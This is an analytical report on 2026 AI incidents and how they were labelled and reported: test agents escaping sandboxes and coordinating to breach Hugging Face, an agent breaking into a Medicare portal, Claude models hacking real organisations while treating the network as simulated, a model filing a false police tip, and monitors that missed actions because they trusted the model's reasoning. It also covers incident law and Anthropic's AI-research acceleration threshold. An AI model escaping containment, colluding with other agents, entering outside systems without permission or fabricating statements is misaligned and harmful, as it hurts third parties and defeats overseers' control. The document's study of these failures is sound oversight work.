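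OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That may be a fair description of what happened in May. But by July 7, when it resumed testing, OpenAI had trained the model for persistence, and some of its staff had seen agents use the store as a message board and take it over. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped what the messages meant. This explains the decision to resume testing, but it also means the company had information that didn't reach the people who needed it.

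OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared credentials and blocked the flaw, but within about two days agents had found another way out and rebuilt their message board in a different form. This is the best evidence that the problem is emergent. Prompt injection also returns in new forms after it is fixed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

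Hindsight makes the attack look more predictable than it was, which fits what Kurtz and Snowden call retrospective coherence. In June, someone could have predicted that agents would escape again, but probably not that they would recruit one another for risky experiments or attack Hugging Face to study a grading check that didn't exist.

This defence doesn't help OpenAI much, because an emergent problem calls for close monitoring and someone ready to stop the test. An alert on June 27 correctly identified the message board, but staff let the test continue. A week later they repaired the store but didn't treat the agents' cooperation as the larger danger. The exact attack was emergent, but by July 7 another escape was foreseeable, and pausing the test until staff understood the messages would have prevented it. OpenAI classified the hazard too low by treating it as a fault in one piece of software.

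In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said it was working on the problem and argued that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If so, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, but a lab should expect a problem that every lab faces. Vaid's results show that researchers can put agents in groups and measure part of the danger before anything goes wrong, so it will be even harder in future for a lab to argue that such a problem was new.

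### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on July 25. In August it published a plan that combines methods for all three regimes. Parts of the plan were still under way at the time.

| Change | Regime it assumes |
|---|---|
| Remove the software store from research sandboxes and block internet access for high-risk tests, except through a controlled cache | Well-understood |
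| Run risky code in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers | Well-understood, with a margin for unknown flaws |
| Have OpenAI's own models regularly attack the test environment | Expert-analysable |
| Test for misaligned behaviour throughout development, including in models for internal use only | Expert-analysable |
| Expand training and tests in which agents interact | Expert-analysable |
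| Monitor agents' reasoning and actions, with staff on call day and night who can stop a run | Emergent |
| Build tools to halt every run of a particular test or type of agent | Emergent |

The containment measures are worthwhile whichever side is right about the cause, because they make both an ordinary escape and an unexpected one harder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes similar repairs. It says the company replaced the stolen credentials, tightened access to its servers and, after an attack that had peaked on a Saturday, arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

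Monitoring is the larger change. OpenAI had long monitored its internal coding agents but had paid less attention to research tests. OpenAI says its new system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the system. Staff also need to act on the alert, which they didn't do in June, and the new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm addresses that failure.

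Monitoring each transcript separately could repeat the original mistake. One reader of the METR investigation worried that coordination between agents would not be visible in any single transcript, and that models summarising the transcripts might be too sympathetic to the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour as an analyst gives some support to the second worry. OpenAI plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate, but staff can apply that rule only if their tools compare agents with one another.

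OpenAI also reports that the instructions and software around its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. That would be a great improvement if the agents were isolated, but it's less reassuring when one agent can post a working method for the others.

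Whatever an agent wrote also remains after staff stop it. The agents that took over OpenAI's computers on July 19 used keys and code from earlier runs, and Vaid's agents copied cheats that a reviewer had already rejected. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created. Staff would have to do this kind of cleanup after every serious alert, before starting the next group of agents.

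## Incidents that were reported late or graded as minor

In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff learned that test agents were using a software store as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. An incident's first label usually determines who investigates it, who hears about it and how soon. If it is labelled a software flaw, engineers repair the flaw and close the case. If it is labelled misbehaviour by a model, researchers have to study the model, and other developers may need a warning. If it is labelled a data breach, the law may set a deadline for telling the people affected. Staff often have to choose the label within a day or two, when they know least about the incident.

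### How much harm, and how well anyone understands the cause

People who call an incident minor may mean that it did little harm, or that there is nothing puzzling about it. These are separate judgements, and each should affect the response.

| | Cause understood | Cause not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | Fix it and keep a record | Investigate, and warn others who may face the same thing |
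| **Serious harm** | Tell the victims and the authorities, then repair | Tell them, and stop the activity until someone can explain it |

Harmless incidents that nobody can explain are the easiest to neglect, because anyone sorting incidents by damage will rank them last. But damage depends partly on luck. An agent that breaks into a server full of public statistics may do very little harm, and the same agent might find patient records on the next server. People can safely give a harmless incident low priority when they understand the problem well enough to predict what a repeat would do, but they can't make that prediction for an emergent problem.

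### A break-in reported as a vulnerability

In November 2026 the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an OpenAI agent that had broken into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates:

- **June 19:** An internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.
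- **By August 12:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **September 11:** Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox.
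- **September 14–15:** They investigated and confirmed that the flaw was real.
- **September 19:** The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, then made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations. He said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that Albanese also told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. It adds that three other government systems might have been compromised.

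OpenAI's label was accurate but incomplete. The email explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. But security staff respond to a vulnerability notice by checking whether the flaw exists and fixing it, and the agency's staff did that. If OpenAI had written that its agent had broken into a government server, the staff would have had to ask what the agent took, where else it had been, and whether OpenAI was running others like it. Ministers would probably have heard within a day or two.

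But the wording can explain only the last nine days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least 29 more to report it, and anyone else could have used the flaw during that time. OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. That gives patients good reason to worry less, but the agency still had to repair the server.

Australian officials had meanwhile responded much faster to a far smaller case. On August 10 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, used the story to illustrate how agents find shortcuts nobody approved (ASD (2026)). OpenAI had recorded the Medicare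 breach by August 12, and the agency would surely have made good use of that larger case too.

### A configuration error that turned out to be half the cause

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. By July 24 it had found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27, although it had trouble reaching one of them, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

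In each test, Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, and took credentials and reached a database of several hundred rows.
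- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Anthropic first judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The prompt had misled the models, and in their written reasoning they treated what they found as a simulation. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because its most recent model had stopped by itself.

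On September 9 Anthropic withdrew this judgement, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the network was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the earlier history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck, because it kept attacking in most re-runs.

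The September assessment also describes more harm than the earlier account did. It mentions that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, and it adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

Each label identified a real cause. The open connection was a well-understood fault, and Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened without it. The behaviour is much less well understood. Anthropic found no single root cause, though it thinks one of its own decisions contributed. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

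If Anthropic had kept its July label of mainly operational for its own incidents, it would have had good reason to check its networks and suppliers but much less reason to change how it trains models. A separate incident suggests that those checks would not have been enough. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, so the cause was not an accidental connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model still took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on August 4, five days after Anthropic had applied the July label.

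Software increasingly gives incidents their first label, and it can make the same mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It had read the model's reasoning and accepted its premise that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. This is a strong argument for having at least one monitor classify a model's actions without reading the model's explanation. Anthropic has also added monitors that stop a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

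### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description", although the website gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

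Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The delay was 81 days, which the police described as two months and called "unacceptable". The police searched their records and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

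Two days after telling the police, Anthropic described the case publicly in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It judged that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins. That seems right about the harm, but the harm was minimal because the police website's spam filter, which Anthropic didn't control, blocked the tip. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

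Part of the cause is fairly well understood. The instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't ban submitting forms in general. Anthropic could add forms to the list, but a list of banned actions is poorly suited to a model that invents its own tasks on pages nobody has checked. It would be safer to use copies of websites or have a person approve each submission.

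Anthropic's broader explanation fits the tip less well. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That may also describe the agent in the Medicare case, which tried one health body and then another. But Haiku doesn't seem to have faced a restriction. It made up evidence to complete a form it had chosen to fill in, and Anthropic would need a different remedy for that.

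A label such as "false statement to the police" would have made it obvious whom to call, and might have helped Anthropic find the tip sooner. By September 9 the company had searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and reported no further cases as severe as the four break-ins. A false tip could easily be left out of that report because it was judged less severe than a break-in. By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

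### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals the weights of a frontier model without authority, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
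4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year.

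The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Providers of high-risk systems have a similar duty under the Act.

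| Case | California | European Code |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | Not reportable: nobody died or was hurt, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI | Arguably a cybersecurity breach, with a report due by August 17 if OpenAI learned of it on August 12 |
| Claude break-ins | Not reportable: no death or injury, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment | Arguably a cybersecurity breach, with a report due by July 29 for the first three |
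| False police tip | Not reportable | Almost certainly not reportable |

The European answers are uncertain because they depend heavily on how serious a breach has to be. Lawyers could also argue over whether the duty covers tests of unreleased models or victims outside the EU.

California's first three categories all depend on harm, so a developer whose model attacked a hospital without hurting anyone could have nothing to report, even if it had no idea why the model did it. The European Code handles unknown causes better because a developer can send a short first report, update it every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and supply a root cause analysis at the end. But the reporting requirement still applies only to serious incidents.

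Both sets of deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so OpenAI's 54 days of not knowing would have broken neither rule. A company that never searches its records never triggers a deadline, which gives companies a slight incentive not to look. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for searching, but a legislature that wants other developers to do the same would have to require it.

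In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examine how California should implement SB 53. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies manage their own risks and disclose what they find, and the state checks their claims. They list the sorting of incident reports among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years, and they say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

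The three cases support them on that last point. Singer and colleagues cite unauthorised access to external databases as a once-hypothetical risk that is now documented, yet two such incidents in 2026 fell outside the law's definition. The state, like everyone else, learned of them from voluntary disclosures and the press. SB 53 gives the state one other source of information, because it requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers could report unexplained incidents in those summaries without a new reporting system, though the legislature might have to widen what the summaries cover.

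### A severity score for jailbreaks

If more reports arrive, someone has to decide which to read first. Security staff already do this for software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades each flaw from 0 to 10. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks. It grades a jailbreak on the ability it unlocks, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

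CVSS also combines what a flaw lets an attacker do with how easily the attacker can do it. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, version 3.1 uses this formula, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

base score = impact + exploitability

A flaw that a stranger can easily use over the internet, without a password or anyone's help, gets the highest exploitability score, 3.887. If it also gives full control of the data and the service, its impact score is 5.873 and the total is 9.8. If it reveals only some data and permits only small changes, its impact score is 2.514 and the total is 6.5.

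The Medicare flaw, which needed no password, would score roughly 6.5 on CVSS if judged by what OpenAI says the agent did, which was to read some files and settings and create a small test file. If an attacker could have used the flaw to take over the server, it would score 9.8. CVSS is meant to give the higher score in that case, because it measures what a flaw makes possible and ignores the damage done so far. A jailbreak scale that works the same way would avoid the most obvious mistake in grading incidents.

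A jailbreak's score would still omit its cause. Engineers can leave the cause of a software flaw out of its score because they usually know the cause by then and record it in a separate catalogue, which has an entry for SQL injection, for example. But nobody may know why a jailbreak works. Suppose two jailbreaks extract the same mildly useful hacking advice with the same ease, so both get the same low score. One works because the developer never trained its classifier on a particular language, and it stops working once the developer adds examples. The other keeps working after retraining, for reasons nobody can find, and might extend to far more dangerous requests, so only this one deserves a research team.

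CVSS 3.1 has an optional adjustment, dropped in the current version, that lowers the score when a report is in doubt. If reports suggest that a flaw exists but its cause is unknown, the scorer multiplies the score by 0.92, which turns 9.8 into 9.1. This is sensible for software, where a vague report may be a false alarm, but it would be a mistake for a jailbreak that plainly works. The simplest solution is to record beside the score whether anyone has explained why the jailbreak works, and to treat the lack of an explanation as a reason to investigate even when the score is low.

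A scale for scoring jailbreaks would not have helped with the three incidents, because nobody had tricked those models into misbehaving.

### Whether reports of near misses would swamp regulators

One objection to reporting harmless puzzles is that there are too many of them. Anthropic's first scan of the 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review. A regulator's staff would need about 153,000 hours to spend one minute on each, or about 85 years of work for one person. Anthropic used Claude to review them and ended up with the same four incidents.

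Companies should sort their alerts before sending any to regulators, which leaves far fewer to report. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, and Anthropic's October report grouped its cases into four categories. A legal duty to report would produce more, since companies tend to report too much when they fear a penalty, but a small office could probably handle hundreds a year.

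International rules for investigating air accidents define a "serious incident" as one in which an accident was highly probable, and a note adds that the difference between the two "lies only in the result". If two aircraft miss each other by a few metres, the event can therefore be investigated even though nobody was hurt. The United States has also had a voluntary reporting system for less serious events since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send in about 100,000 reports a year, and experienced analysts read them and issue alerts about urgent hazards. NASA runs the system, so the reports don't go to the regulator that could punish the pilot. NASA removes names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes are excluded.

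A crash helped bring that system about. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

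OpenAI has had an incident something like the United near miss. Nolan (2026) reported in September that a swarm of the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. The events closely resembled those that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters had published the story. A prompt report could have shown other developers, and anyone who runs a public website, what groups of agents could do. Disclosure has already helped another developer once, when OpenAI's published account of the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to find its own break-ins.

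The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot knows at once that another aircraft came too close, while an AI company may have to search millions of transcripts to discover a near miss. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers and have some protection when they report. An AI company that reports a near miss gives plaintiffs evidence, and OpenAI is already facing a lawsuit from California. AI companies would probably report more to a body that can't sue them and that publishes lessons without names. But victims and the public would then learn less about which company was responsible. Such a system should therefore exclude any case in which a model entered somebody else's computers, because the owners need to know immediately.

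Sensible rules might require companies to report within days whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission, whatever the harm. They could report other unexplained actions confidentially every three months, and give only totals for events they can explain.

Companies would then have an incentive to claim they understood everything. Anthropic had an honest and plausible explanation for its incidents within a week, and withdrew it 41 days later. A regulator could guard against this by asking companies to test their explanations before it closes a case. If a company blames a misleading prompt, it should correct the prompt, run the model again in a sealed copy of the environment, and see whether the behaviour stops. Anthropic's re-runs of Mythos 5 were a version of this test, and they led the company to withdraw its explanation.

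## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic could test its first explanation of the Claude break-ins by re-running a model with different evidence. It had no such test for how much its models were speeding up its own research, another question it faced in 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for that speed-up, and on November 10 the company announced that it had reached the threshold. The announcement relied on a forecast, and the measurements available at the time were consistent with the threshold having been reached or not.

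### A doubling in the rate of progress

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. The threshold applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, because models are probably strongest there and their effect is easier to judge. Faster AI research could also make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly.

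Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two things is true:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because of the automation of AI research.

For the second condition to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

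The policy includes an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year a developer trains with three times as much computing power as the year before and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 3 × 3 = 9-fold gain. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer moving at double the rate makes an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate (log 18 ÷ log 9).

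Anthropic warns that meeting its threshold is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how large the difference could be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic. On the policy's own numbers, if computing power still grows only threefold in a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so faster thinking alone helps less than it seems. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour.

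Cotra estimates, under a range of assumptions, that Anthropic would cross the threshold only once AI let each researcher do everything four to nine times faster. As researchers use up the easy ideas, they need still more help to keep up the pace, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times.

### Why Anthropic kept rewording it

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024, partly as an early warning that models might soon automate research in other fields. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two, with one level for models that could do all entry-level research work and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate overall scaling.

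Anthropic reworded the threshold again in April 2026, after further discussion of how to apply it. It called the changes mostly clarifications but said that some were substantive and brought the wording closer to its original intent. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that a company has not crossed the threshold if progress is steady or slowing, even if it is still dramatically faster than it would be without AI.

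Suppose growth in computing power slows and good ideas run short, so that a year without AI would bring only a threefold gain, but AI tools raise it to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold gains now happen in one, but the models still improve ninefold a year, as they did before. Anthropic argues that the slowdown and the help from AI could keep cancelling out, which would be a strong reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate.

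Excluding this case is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". The case still carries risk, though, because half the company's progress would already come from AI, and its pace would jump if the other constraints eased.

The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic made the change five weeks before reporting that it hadn't reached the threshold. The revision probably didn't determine that result, since Anthropic's progress was speeding up at the time.

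Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It requires comparing how fast models improve with how fast they would have improved without help from AI. Testers can measure the actual rate, at least on tasks with clear answers, but nobody can observe what the rate would have been without that help.

### The August report and its private version

In February 2026, Anthropic's first Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and agreed with the rating, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

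The second Risk Report, published on August 14, addressed that possibility. Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low", though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less confident in that rating because models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

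The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

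Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but obscured how close that estimate was to the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

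The result in August depended heavily on the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. For automated research, it has to determine that the threshold has been met. If it had used the "can't rule out" test here, its own private sentence would have been enough to activate safeguards as a precaution in August.

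### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day as its review, METR published a much larger study of the speed-up itself, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa notes that the investigators saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

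The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, scores rise nearly as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace.

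The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the estimate of 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the wider comparison is probably the misleading one.

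People also disagree about whether the pace changed permanently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a single leap when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a leap followed by a more modest acceleration also fits quite well.

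| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| One indicator from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| A leap with Claude Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.63 after the leap |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

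METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared recent progress with the average pace of an earlier period, which it warned may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy uses the fastest sustained pace. If that pace had been 20% above METR's baseline, for example, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

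If the guess is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in the rate, and AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. That share is enough under the policy, which only requires AI to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling.

In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the tenfold speed-up in her calculation, but it supports her model only weakly. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence and had warned in its May review that such surveys seldom produce well-calibrated answers. A speed-up for staff also doesn't mean that AI is doing research alone. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described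 "signs of life".

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

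Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and the team was not unanimous. One of its members had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. These disclosures count in METR's favour, but readers still can't examine the hidden evidence themselves.

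### Why measurement could not settle it

The threshold is two, and METR's main interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic could accept every number in that analysis and still defend either answer about whether the threshold has been crossed. If we read the interval loosely as a probability distribution with 1.9 in the middle, the chance that the true figure is above two is about 40%.

Anthropic's decision also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If there is a 40% chance that the threshold has been crossed, declaring it met is the better choice when missing a real crossing would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm (0.6 ÷ 0.4). Many people would agree that a missed crossing is that much worse, since this hazard could make every other hazard arrive sooner. Others would point to the cost of safeguards and the delay in benefits, and reading the benchmarks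 more carefully won't settle that disagreement.

More precise measurement would be of limited help when the true figure is close to the threshold of two. To show that a true figure of 1.9 was below two, METR would have to cut the upper part of its margin of error from 0.9 to 0.1. If errors shrink with the square root of the amount of independent evidence, that would take about 81 times as much evidence. A true figure of three would be much easier to distinguish from two, but by then Anthropic would be well past the threshold.

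### The November 10 determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it warned in an amended prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in a second amendment that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on anything it had seen current models do.

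The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, is dated one day earlier. In this published account of the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers only Claude Mythos 5.2, whereas the prospectus concerns the progress Anthropic expects to make overall. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

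Allowing a forecast to count toward the threshold is sensible, because waiting for conclusive measurements might have delayed Anthropic's declaration until the acceleration was far advanced. But outsiders can't check the forecast, since Anthropic removed details of forecasts, among other material, from METR's report. The company could have declared the threshold met earlier or later on the same public evidence. It may have chosen November partly because a prospectus has to warn investors about important risks.

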